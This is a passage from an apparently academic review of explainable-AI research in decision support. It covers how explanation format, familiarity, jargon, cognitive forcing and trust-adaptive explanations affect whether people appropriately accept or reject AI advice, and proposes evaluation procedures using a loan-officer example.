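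The same study shows how fitting explanations to experts' reasoning can make them less faithful to the model. The researchers took the two features that an attribution method ranked as most influential. If medical experts had not listed a feature as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that the experts had listed. A physician would then read two sensible reasons and could not know that the model had relied more on something else. Even so, most of the physicians would not have used any of the explanations with a colleague, partly because they did not know how reliable the explanations and predictions were.

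If unfamiliar reasoning burdens users, it should increase their mental effort. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) measured mental effort among 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then with its probabilities as well, then with a marking of the suspected tumour, and finally with a marking that distinguished areas of high and low confidence. Each stage had ten images.

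Reported mental demand did not change significantly as the explanations grew. Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale when the AI first marked the tumour's location than when it gave only a diagnosis. It was 0.21 points higher at each of the two other stages with added information, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the results.

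Rezaeian and colleagues varied how much the AI explained, not how familiar its reasoning was. Finding a tumour on an image is close to what radiologists already do, so unfamiliar reasoning seems unlikely to have caused the extra stress. A marking in an unexpected place might be stressful for a better reason, because it makes a radiologist doubt what she saw. An evaluator who looks only for low effort would count this stress as a fault.

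### The case against matching

An AI that reasons exactly like its user will make the same mistakes. Suppose the officer and an AI each judge 80 of 100 applications correctly. If they are wrong about the same 20, they never disagree, and no explanation can help her do better than 80. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 40 applications, and each is right about 20 of them. An officer who could settle every disagreement correctly would get all 100 right.

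Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a different approach may detect errors that people miss. Their ideal AI, which reasons as the user would with enough time and information, would still catch some of these errors. It would catch the officer's slips, such as misreading a payslip late in the afternoon, but it would not tell her that the 40% limit excludes many people who would have repaid.

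But the officer gains from disagreements only if she can judge them. Unfamiliar reasoning may provide more errors to correct while making each one harder to recognise. Matching the AI's reasoning to the officer's does the opposite. Which effect is larger will depend on the task and on how well the designer translates the AI's reasons.

A familiar explanation may also persuade people to accept advice they should reject. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) compared feature attributions, examples and a combination of the two in an experiment with 274 participants. They found no evidence that any of these improved reliance over advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations contained examples, although these explanations seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. Cau and Spano cite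 a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which explanations that people perceived as easy to understand were also more misleading.

Some results of Cau and Spano's own experiment are awkward for advocates of matching, because the explanations that participants found hardest to understand may have helped them most. On average, participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions (p = 0.015). Compared with no AI, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.48, and feature attributions by about 1.40.

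The accuracy result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Because Cau and Spano tested several hypotheses, they set a significance threshold of p < 0.01 in advance. Neither counterfactuals (p = 0.0149) nor attributions (p = 0.0349) met this threshold, and direct comparisons found no difference in accuracy between any two of the six groups. The data therefore don't show that counterfactuals are better than attributions, but they do give designers a reason not to choose an explanation by asking users which one is easiest to understand.

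In an exploratory analysis, counterfactuals were associated with higher accuracy on requests where the AI was wrong (+0.87 on the statistical model's scale). The effect almost disappeared where the AI was right (0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03). If that pattern is real, counterfactuals helped people resist bad advice, perhaps because the altered applications made the AI's priorities look odd. But only three of each participant's eight requests came with wrong advice, and the researchers had not predicted the pattern.

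It is also unclear which explanation was familiar. The loan participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, and the German physicians rated them below attributions. Yet Cau and Spano recommend counterfactuals because they resemble human reasoning, and Liedeker and colleagues note that they are popular for the same reason. People often explain things by saying what would have made a difference. Most of the loan participants had little or no experience of approving loans, so they had no professional habit for an explanation to match. Designers can't tell from the format alone whether an explanation is familiar, so they have to find out how the intended users reason.

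### An experiment on familiarity

To separate familiarity from accuracy, researchers would have to vary how familiar an explanation is while keeping the recommendations the same. They could randomly assign half of the participants to learn to judge loan applications by checking them against limits, and the other half by adding up points. Both groups would practise with feedback until they were equally accurate.

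The researchers would then build two models, one that applies limits and one that adds points, and select applications on which both give the same recommendation, including some on which both are wrong. All participants would receive the same advice. Within each group, equal numbers would see the limits model's reasons and the points model's reasons, and the rest would see no reasons. Both kinds of explanation would be faithful to their models and similar in length. Each kind would be familiar to some participants and unfamiliar to others, so the researchers would not mistake the effect of an easier format for the effect of familiarity.

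If participants answered before and after seeing the advice, their switching and resisting shares would distinguish three possible effects:

| Effect of familiar reasoning | Switching to right advice | Resisting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people judge the advice | More often | More often |
| Only makes the advice more persuasive | More often | Less often |
| Only makes people more critical | Less often | More often |

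The researchers could also change one fact in an application and ask participants what the model would now recommend. That would test the link between familiar reasoning and understanding, which Keswani and colleagues had to assume, without relying on participants' impressions of their own understanding.

A second experiment could test whether people catch more errors when a model reasons differently from them. The two models would again be equally accurate but would make mistakes on different applications. People trained to use limits would work with one model or the other. If they did better with the points model, the benefit of correcting more errors would outweigh the difficulty of following its reasons. An hour of training creates a weaker habit than ten years in a bank, so researchers would then need to repeat both experiments with working loan officers.

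## Deciding what knowledge users need

An explanation that follows reasoning familiar to users still helps them little if they can't tell when it is wrong. Rejecting a bad explanation can require three kinds of knowledge. *Task knowledge* is knowledge of the subject, such as which facts about a borrower bear on repayment. *Form knowledge* is the ability to read the chart, number or sentence that presents the explanation. *Knowledge of limits* is knowing what the explanation leaves out.

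Suppose the loan officer sees a recommendation to decline with the reason "No co-applicant: −0.12".

| Knowledge | What she has to work out | What happens if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether applying alone is a good reason to expect default | She accepts a bad reason |
| Form | Whether −0.12 is a change in the model's score or a 12% higher risk of default | She misjudges how much the reason counts |
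| Limits | Whether the figure shows that the model is right | She mistakes a description of the model for evidence about the applicant |

People often have one kind of knowledge without the others. An officer with thirty years at the bank may know that many single applicants repay, yet misread the number. The data scientist who built the chart can define the number exactly but may never have judged a payslip. The applicant may understand neither the number nor the bank's policy, but he knows his own circumstances, so he may be the first to notice that the credit history on file belongs to someone else.

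### What AI training does and doesn't teach

Technical training should at least help users with the form of an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) compared 96 university students on an AI course with 83 online workers who knew nothing about programming or AI. Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in their commentary. One gave reasons in English, for example that it was waiting for a gap between the boulders. Another just announced each move ("I will stand still"). The third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

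The numbers were the program's estimates of how much future reward each move would bring, and the program always chose the move with the highest estimate. The researchers didn't tell participants what the numbers meant. Someone who knew could have seen which move the program rated best, but not why.

Participants then ranked the robots on five qualities. The robot that gave reasons did best overall. The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent. The online workers ranked the robot with the announcements above the one with the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. All three robots used the same program, so none was more intelligent than the others.

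The two groups gave different reasons for being impressed. Many students took the numbers as a sign of a proper algorithm and thought they could use them to find faults, even when they admitted they didn't understand them. Only a small minority worked out that each number stood for a move. Some online workers thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't follow it. The students' training had given them more form knowledge, but many still overestimated what they could learn from the numbers.

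Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiment measured impressions rather than reliance. The groups also differed less clearly than the comments suggest. When ranking the robots by intelligence, they did not differ significantly on the robot with the numbers (p = 0.178), but the students ranked the robot that announced its moves lower than the other group did.

Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Each data scientist had a printed tutorial and one of two widely used tools for explaining models. The researchers had planted faults in the data and asked a question about each affected input.

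| Planted fault | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Ages of 10% of the high earners replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in two formats | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The altered ages made predicted income jump at exactly 38. To see what was wrong, a participant had to read the curve correctly, know that earnings don't jump at a single age, and realise that a chart can describe a model accurately even when the model has learned from faulty data. Participants did much better when asked whether a model built on 1994 data would work today. Ten of the 11 saw the problem, probably because the question pointed to it.

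The printed tutorial was not enough even for people who build models for a living, as few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, Kaur and colleagues found that people leaned towards deploying a model even when its explanations were deliberate nonsense, although the more experienced did so less. Everyone in the smaller study used a tool, so we can't tell from it whether the charts made people less careful.

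### Easy explanations and what they leave out

Cau and Spano's warning that easy explanations can mislead comes from an experiment on knowledge of limits, reported in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. Xuan, Small and colleagues asked 200 people in the UK to read explanations of a model that predicted other people's risk of chronic disease from seven measurements, such as weight and blood sugar. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. All the explanations were faithful to the model.

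Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. A bar chart ranked the measurements by their importance to the model as a whole. A coloured map showed how the prediction for one person would change as two of the measurements varied. A counterfactual described a change that would have led to a low-risk prediction. The fourth kind showed the whole model as a formula or a decision tree.

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled one statement and left the other open, so the right answer for the open one was "cannot infer". For the bar chart, one open statement was that raising a person's body mass index (BMI, a ratio of weight to height) and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction. A loan officer could misread a similar chart that ranks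 "length of employment" first by assuming that longer is always better.

On statements that the explanation settled, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the whole model. They also rated the map and the bar chart as easier to understand. They did worse on statements that the explanation left open, answering 39% correctly with the counterfactual and significantly fewer with the other three kinds of explanation. With the bar chart and the whole model, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

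Participants who scored higher on the settled statements, which tested whether they understood what an explanation stated, did not do significantly better on the open ones, which tested whether they recognised what it omitted. People with a background in science or engineering scored somewhat higher on the settled statements (2.74 out of 4, against 2.46) but had no clear advantage on the open ones. An evaluator who tests only whether users can read a chart will therefore not learn whether they recognise what it omits.

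Two features of the test may make the gap look larger than it is. The correct answer for half of the eight statements was "cannot infer", but participants chose it less than twice on average, perhaps because they expected a question to have an answer. Some may also have used what they knew about health. Most people have heard that a higher BMI is bad for them, so they could have judged that statement without thinking that the chart confirmed it. If so, their task knowledge filled a gap in the explanation without their noticing. This is also a risk in practice, because a model might have learned something odd about BMI and these readers would not suspect it.

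### Jargon and how to correct its effect

Technical words can also hide a gap. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some participants read that some candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it can result in visible light. This explanation is circular because it restates what it should explain. Others read a version in which "charged leptons collide" and release light as "electromagnetic waves".

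Adding jargon to circular explanations raised their satisfaction ratings by 0.68 points. Replacing plain words in them with jargon raised satisfaction by 0.40 points but lowered comprehensibility by 0.48. For complete explanations, adding jargon made no clear difference to satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon lowered it.

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when it uses plain words, but assume that unfamiliar terms fill it. Participants did report fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. The effect also appeared with invented words such as "dryholysis", so readers can't have learned anything from the terms.

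Two exercises weakened the illusion but did not eliminate it. In one experiment, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required the complete explanation, and jargon's advantage in satisfaction shrank from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In another, participants read one explanation with jargon and one without, then wrote their own, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. After writing, they rated their ability to explain the topic they had read about in jargon lower than before, and the topic they had read about in plain words higher.

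Participants rated these explanations of science without having to act on any advice, but the same problem can easily arise in a decision aid. A loan officer who reads "Declined because the profile indicates elevated default propensity" learns only that the model predicts the applicant won't repay, which she already knew from the recommendation. A writer whose grammar checker flags a "dangling modifier" may be in a similar position. The loan officer has been given a reason only if she can tell from the screen which fact in the file makes default likely.

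### People who misjudge their own skill

Whether someone looks for gaps in the AI's reasons may depend on how good she thinks she is at the task. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this in a two-step experiment with 249 online participants. They answered logic questions about short texts, with advice from an AI that was right about two thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

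| Participants' estimate of their score | Accuracy | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves mostly kept their own answers when the AI was right, but they also resisted wrong advice less often than people who underrated themselves. He et al. attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their competence.

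Half of the participants took a short tutorial that gave the correct answers to four practice questions and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Everyone then answered six more questions. Among people who had misjudged themselves and took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Some of them relied on the AI more than before, and others relied on it less.

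| | Had overrated themselves (50 people) | Had underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to right advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

The improvements among people who had overrated themselves did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of p < 0.0125, but the declines among those who had underrated themselves all did. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have given the second group an inflated view of their ability, or put them off the AI by showing them one of its mistakes.

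Luck is a simpler explanation. Suppose two equally able people each guess that they got four of six questions right. One has a lucky round and gets five, so she counts as underrating herself. The other gets three and counts as overrating himself. In the next round, her score will probably fall and his will probably rise, whether or not they take a tutorial. Both groups did end up near the average, at 55% and 51%. Luck could also explain part of the first table, because people who score low are more likely to have overestimated their score.

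The researchers assigned the tutorial at random, so comparing people who received it with people who didn't avoids this problem. Across all participants, this comparison found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the tutorial helped some people and harmed others. The explanations, which highlighted the parts of the text that the AI's logic relied on, made no detectable difference either. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a later dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes that explanations can themselves give users an illusion of understanding, which may lead them to rely on the AI too much.

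### Experts and beginners

Task knowledge should help people notice bad reasons, as the bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues suggested. But people who know a subject may also dismiss good advice. In research by Logg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, experts discounted an algorithm's advice more than lay people did. In a study by Schaffer and colleagues, also cited by He and colleagues, people who reported more familiarity with a task relied less on an automated assistant.

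In a hospital, a trainee radiologist may accept a wrong AI diagnosis because the area marked on the scan looks plausible, while a consultant may overrule a correct one because she trusts her own eye. An average across both groups could look reassuring and hide both errors. The hospital should therefore measure separately how often trainees and consultants switch to the AI's diagnosis and how often they resist it. The test should use scans with known diagnoses and include some wrong advice.

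Learning that an AI can be wrong is more useful to people who can recognise a wrong answer, so training may affect users differently depending on how good they are at the task. In an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, a lesson about machine learning reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task but did not change the behaviour of those who were not.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

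A designer can start by writing a bad explanation and listing what someone would have to know to reject it. Suppose the AI recommends declining an applicant and gives the reason "Short credit history: −0.15", although the documents show that he has repaid a credit card for ten years. The officer has to know that the card counts as credit history and where to find it in the documents, that a negative number counts against the applicant, and that 0.15 is large enough to have changed the recommendation. She also has to know that the model doesn't check its inputs, so a precise figure can be wrong because a record is missing.

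The next step is to test real users, including new staff, on cases with known answers. The experiments in this section supply most of the questions:

- Officers judge statements about the explanation as true, false or impossible to infer, as in the disease-risk study. "The model would approve him if he had a longer credit history" belongs in the last group if the screen doesn't show the cut-off.
- Some cases contain planted faults, like those in the census data. Others have sound explanations, so that an officer can't pass by objecting to everything.
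- Officers explain the recommendation in their own words and answer one follow-up question about it.
- At the end, they estimate how many cases they got right.

A small test can reveal a serious problem but can't prove that an explanation is safe. If 14 of 20 officers catch a planted fault, the true rate among all officers could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If only three of 20 catch it, the designer has enough evidence of a serious problem to stop.

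The kind of mistake points to the remedy:

| What users get wrong | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| They misread the number or chart | Simplify it, for example by replacing −0.15 with "counted strongly against" |
| They infer things the explanation doesn't show | State the omission next to the chart, then test again |
| They can't tell a good reason from a bad one | Train them on cases with known outcomes |
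| They still accept bad explanations afterwards | Drop the explanation |

Simplifying an explanation can lead people to read too much into it, as they did with the easiest explanations in the disease-risk study. A designer who replaces a number with a phrase should ask again what the explanation leaves out. Even without an explanation, the officer could still see the model's recommendation and its record on similar applications.

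### Who pays for training

Training is often the easiest remedy to choose because the person choosing it doesn't have to do it. Suppose a bank has 300 loan officers and each needs three hours to learn to read a chart. Training them all would initially take 900 working hours. If a fifth of the officers leave every year, training their replacements would take another 180 hours annually. The software company might be able to design a clearer chart in a few weeks, but then the company would have to do the work instead of its customers.

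If the bank's officers have to train while handling as many applications as before, they must give up their own time or take less care over each case. If the training doesn't work, applicants are harmed by wrong refusals, while the bank can point to a completed course and blame the officer. The data scientists' tutorial shows that completing a course can be weak evidence that the training worked.

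Before it buys the software, a bank can shift some of this cost to the company by asking it to test the explanations on a sample of the bank's officers and report how many bad ones the officers catch, with and without training. If the officers need training, the bank should add the cost of their working time to the price when comparing products.

Applicants are different, because no one can expect them to take a course in reading one refusal letter. Whoever writes the letter has to make it understandable to someone with no training and state plainly what it doesn't show.

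## Deciding when and how much to explain

Even a loan officer who can read an explanation and spot its gaps may not want one. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied everyday use of what they call "low-cost" software that adapts to its users. The 21 people they interviewed didn't always need an explanation to understand the software and tended to think that viewing one would take more effort than it was worth. Another 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries.

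That figure probably understates how often an explanation would help, because people have no reason to ask for one when they don't suspect a mistake. A loan officer also has more to lose from a bad recommendation than most users of everyday software do. But if she also seldom wants explanations, a bank that puts one beside each of the forty applications she handles a day will produce a lot of unwanted text.

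### How long people look

People often spend little time on explanations they didn't ask for. In the experiment with the hidden instruction, which used the two-step design, Spillner and colleagues asked 283 participants to predict which university students would drop out. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Participants took about 1.9 times as long over their final answer when the explanation highlighted facts about the student as when there was no explanation, 3.2 times as long when it was a bar chart, and 4 times as long when it was a written text. All three formats contained the same information. Some of the extra time with the text was spent reading it. Participants took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with their first answer, so people seem to look harder when something surprises them.

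Participants who gave their final answer within two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. People probably linger over difficult cases, so this doesn't mean that reading explanations does harm. But a bank can't use the time its officers spend on a screen to measure how well they are checking it.

### What each option asks of the user

A designer can show an explanation every time or withhold it until some condition is met, and this choice changes what the user has to do.

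| When the explanation appears | What the user has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Read it in every case | She stops reading |
| On request | Notice that she needs it | She feels sure and never asks |
| Only when the system is unsure | Handle an occasional interruption | Confident mistakes come without a warning |
| After her own answer | Solve the case first | Every case takes longer |
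| As a question | Work out an answer | It asks about something she has already considered |

Explanations on request would suit the people who kept diaries, but this approach depends on users knowing when they need help. The participants who overrated their scores in the logic experiment would presumably ask least often. Showing explanations only when the AI disagrees with the user's first answer would also reduce reading, but users would then get no explanation to help them catch a mistake they share with the AI.

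### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely study individual explanations and instead form a general view of whether to follow an AI. They tested cognitive forcing with 199 online participants. The technique comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgements.

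Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. It suggested four replacements and gave the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

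In two designs, participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these added a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing. Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. The researchers found no significant differences between the designs within each approach, so the next table combines them.

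| | No AI | Shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed on what to remove | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best removal and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best removal and replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Wrong advice followed on the full decision | – | 30% | 26% |

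Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance in choosing what to remove, from 64% to 48%. Overreliance in the full decision fell from 30% to 26%, but this could be due to chance. Even with forcing, participants who received wrong advice did much worse than people who had no AI.

Forcing also didn't raise accuracy across all meals. Since participants did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they removed the right ingredient in roughly 67% of those cases, compared with 72% when they saw everything at once. Some of the fall in overreliance may therefore have happened because people used the AI less, especially where they had to click to see its advice, rather than because they judged it better. In the later student experiment, answering first made people more likely to accept wrong advice, which is another reason to doubt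 that forcing reliably reduces overreliance.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for wanting to use the system again, but these differences were not significant. Participants who trusted and liked a design more tended to perform worse when the AI was wrong, which is better evidence than these ratings that effective designs are unpopular.

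Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. In the higher half, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice on what to remove from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The researchers warn that forcing may mostly help people who already do well at such tasks. That is possible, but a significant drop in only one half doesn't prove that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, the share who removed the right ingredient rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the higher half and from 9% to 26% in the lower. Participants in the higher half also trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

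All this would take up bank officers' time. A 30-second wait on each of forty applications adds 20 minutes to an officer's day, and some of that time goes to cases where she and the AI are both right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to change the outcome, which requires a way to predict those cases.

### Prompts for checking an AI's plan

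Before starting a longer task, a language model often writes a plan listing the steps it will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people think about the plan helps them find faults in it. Their 214 online participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), and the draft based on each of these plans repeated its error.

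Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. Some then had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Others chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. Some did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

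People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered what might change accepted it most often. Overreliance differed significantly only between these two groups, not between either of them and the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions works better than asking nothing. Some people also dropped out, leaving 45 in the assumptions group and 60 in the control group, and the 45 who finished the assumptions exercise may have been more patient than average.

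A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, the assumptions exercise reduced the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no exercise (an odds ratio of 0.45). However, participants also did better on tasks with errors, whereas in the raw results they did worse. The researchers may have caused this discrepancy by accidentally coding accurate feedback as inaccurate in the adjusted analysis. The adjusted result would then favour the assumptions exercise rather than count against it.

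Participants who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than those who did only one, but they did not catch significantly more errors. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that an exercise helped one person who had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, this person went back to the plan and noticed that one step would have required the AI to have information missing from the source material. Another person found that the what-if questions interrupted their thinking.

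### Explanations that adapt to trust

A system could also change what it explains according to how much the user currently trusts it. In the experiments behind *Adjust for Trust*, lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 cases with a simulated AI, answering before and after seeing its advice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

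Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then tried to correct for this. If a participant's trust was 4 or below, they saw a short text supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The next table gives the range of results across three set-ups: science questions with an AI whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, the same questions with an overconfident AI, and the medical diagnoses.

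| | Supporting text when trust was low | Reasons for doubt when trust was high |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance | 13–31% lower | – |
| Overreliance | – | 10–23% lower |
| Both kinds of error combined | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final answers | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

The largest reduction in inappropriate reliance, 38%, comes from the best of the three set-ups and applies only when trust was low and the participant had disagreed with the AI. The measure adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, even though right advice was much more common, so a 38% reduction doesn't mean 38% fewer mistakes.

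Showing the same texts in every case worked less well and sometimes did harm. Doctors who always saw a supporting explanation made less accurate final decisions than doctors who never saw one. The researchers suspect that people who always see explanations come across many misleading ones and stop believing them.

When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after they saw the advice also reduced overreliance, even without an explanation. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not reduce underreliance. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning, and a bank should hesitate to influence its staff this way even if it worked.

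With a real language model, Llama 3.1, the approach reduced underreliance at low trust from 65.1% to 44.4% and overreliance at high trust from 56.4% to 42.4%. These experiments used groups of only 20 or 30 people. Supporting texts also came with a 15-second wait, so the wait may explain part of the improvement. Because an explanation can change a person's trust, the low-trust cases in one group may not be comparable with those in another.

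The bigger obstacle is that participants reported their trust after every case, which few people would tolerate at work. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from what happened during the session, using information such as the AI's recent accuracy. The best estimates correlated only moderately with what people reported (0.509), and none of the methods reliably detected moments of very high or low trust. Participants also learned the right answer straight away, which loan officers don't.

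Another problem with choosing explanations by trust is that the system presents arguments for its answer when the user is doubtful and against it when she is confident, whether or not the answer is right. Two officers with the same application could see opposite arguments, and the bank would need a record of which one each officer saw if it later had to account for the decision. The researchers acknowledge that high trust may also be justified if the AI is much better than the user.

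### Questions in place of explanations

A question can give users the same information as an explanation while letting them draw the conclusion. For example, software could rephrase "the patient has the flu because of a headache" as "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023) in which people judged the logic of such claims better when they read them as questions. Noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow is useful, but a doctor still has to work out the right diagnosis.

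*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for choosing treatments for chronic low back pain. The prototype predicts how well three treatments will work and displays questions based on the patient's data. One question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%. This is a counterfactual explanation phrased as a question, and it might lead a clinician to try therapy before surgery.

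Six spine specialists who saw the prototype mostly doubted that the questions would help them. Some questions were about things they always considered, such as previous operations, and others were about things they thought less important, such as the patient's age. But they thought questions could remind them to check something at the end of a long day, or teach beginners how the software works. They wanted questions they could answer and act on, that went beyond their usual reasoning, and that came at the right time without demanding too much.

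Those requirements are hard to meet together. To ask a loan officer about something she has overlooked, the software needs information about what she normally looks at. A fixed question such as "How confident are you?" is easy to produce, but after a few days she will probably answer it without thinking. The specialists gave only their opinions, so someone would still have to test whether the questions improve any decisions.

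### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) objects in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that cognitive forcing only delays the AI's recommendation. Users still end up accepting or rejecting that recommendation, and the explanation still covers nothing else. His alternative, evaluative AI, helps users test their own ideas. Sporsem and colleagues connected this approach with their work on infants.

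Miller illustrates this with a doctor who must assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories. The software highlights three plausible ones without choosing between them. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, she selects it and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support her diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can examine the other two diagnoses in the same way before she decides.

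Evaluative AI partly addresses the problem of unfamiliar reasoning. It lets a doctor concentrate on what is wrong with the patient, whereas an ordinary explanation also requires her to work out why the model gave its answer. Miller draws on research in which experts used intuition to narrow down the possibilities and then looked for evidence about each one. He also warns against designs that try to suppress intuition, citing a gastroenterology study in which intuition produced better diagnoses than systematic deduction.

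For the loan officer with a 40% debt limit, the software could list the applicant's debts as a reason to decline and his long employment as a reason not to. She would immediately see that the question is whether a secure job can make up for high debts, whereas with the bar chart she had to work that out herself. But if the software expressed the evidence as −0.15 and +0.20, she would have to weigh points again. In the medical example, a doctor who relies on the shortlist may never consider the right diagnosis if it isn't among the three.

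Evaluative AI also gives users more work, because they have to form a hypothesis, read evidence on both sides and weigh it themselves. Miller doubts that this will reduce mental effort, expects users to like it less than recommendations, and admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. An officer with forty applications a day could use it only for the unusual ones. Miller also mentions a lighter version in which the user chooses an answer and the software intervenes only if it strongly disagrees.

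Support for the idea comes mostly from theory. Miller reports that at one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred a friend who gives an answer and defends it to one who offers evidence about their own ideas. He had named the first friend Bluster and the second Prudence, which probably biased the choice. A 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues, summarised by Fischer and colleagues, is a more useful test. Presenting physicians with evidence for and against a diagnosis did little to improve their accuracy, but they valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions. As with the visual puzzles, it is doubtful that greater confidence is a benefit when accuracy barely improves.

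Evaluators will also need different measures for such a system, because without a recommendation they can't count how often users switch to correct advice or resist wrong advice. They can still compare the accuracy and speed of people who use the system with those of people who get an ordinary recommendation or no help.

### Choosing by stakes, time and ease of checking

The table below combines these results with the earlier ones on checking. Its suggestions are judgements for a designer to test, because none of the experiments above varied all three conditions together and the evidence on asking for an answer first is mixed. A decision can fall into more than one row, for example, when a loan officer can check the figures but not the forecast.

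| Stakes | Time | Checking the answer | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | Easy | A recommendation, with an explanation on request |
| Low | Any | Hard | A recommendation, with the system's record of accuracy |
| High | Short | Easy | The fact or passage that settles the answer, always visible |
| High | Short | Hard | The system's record on similar cases, which users study beforehand |
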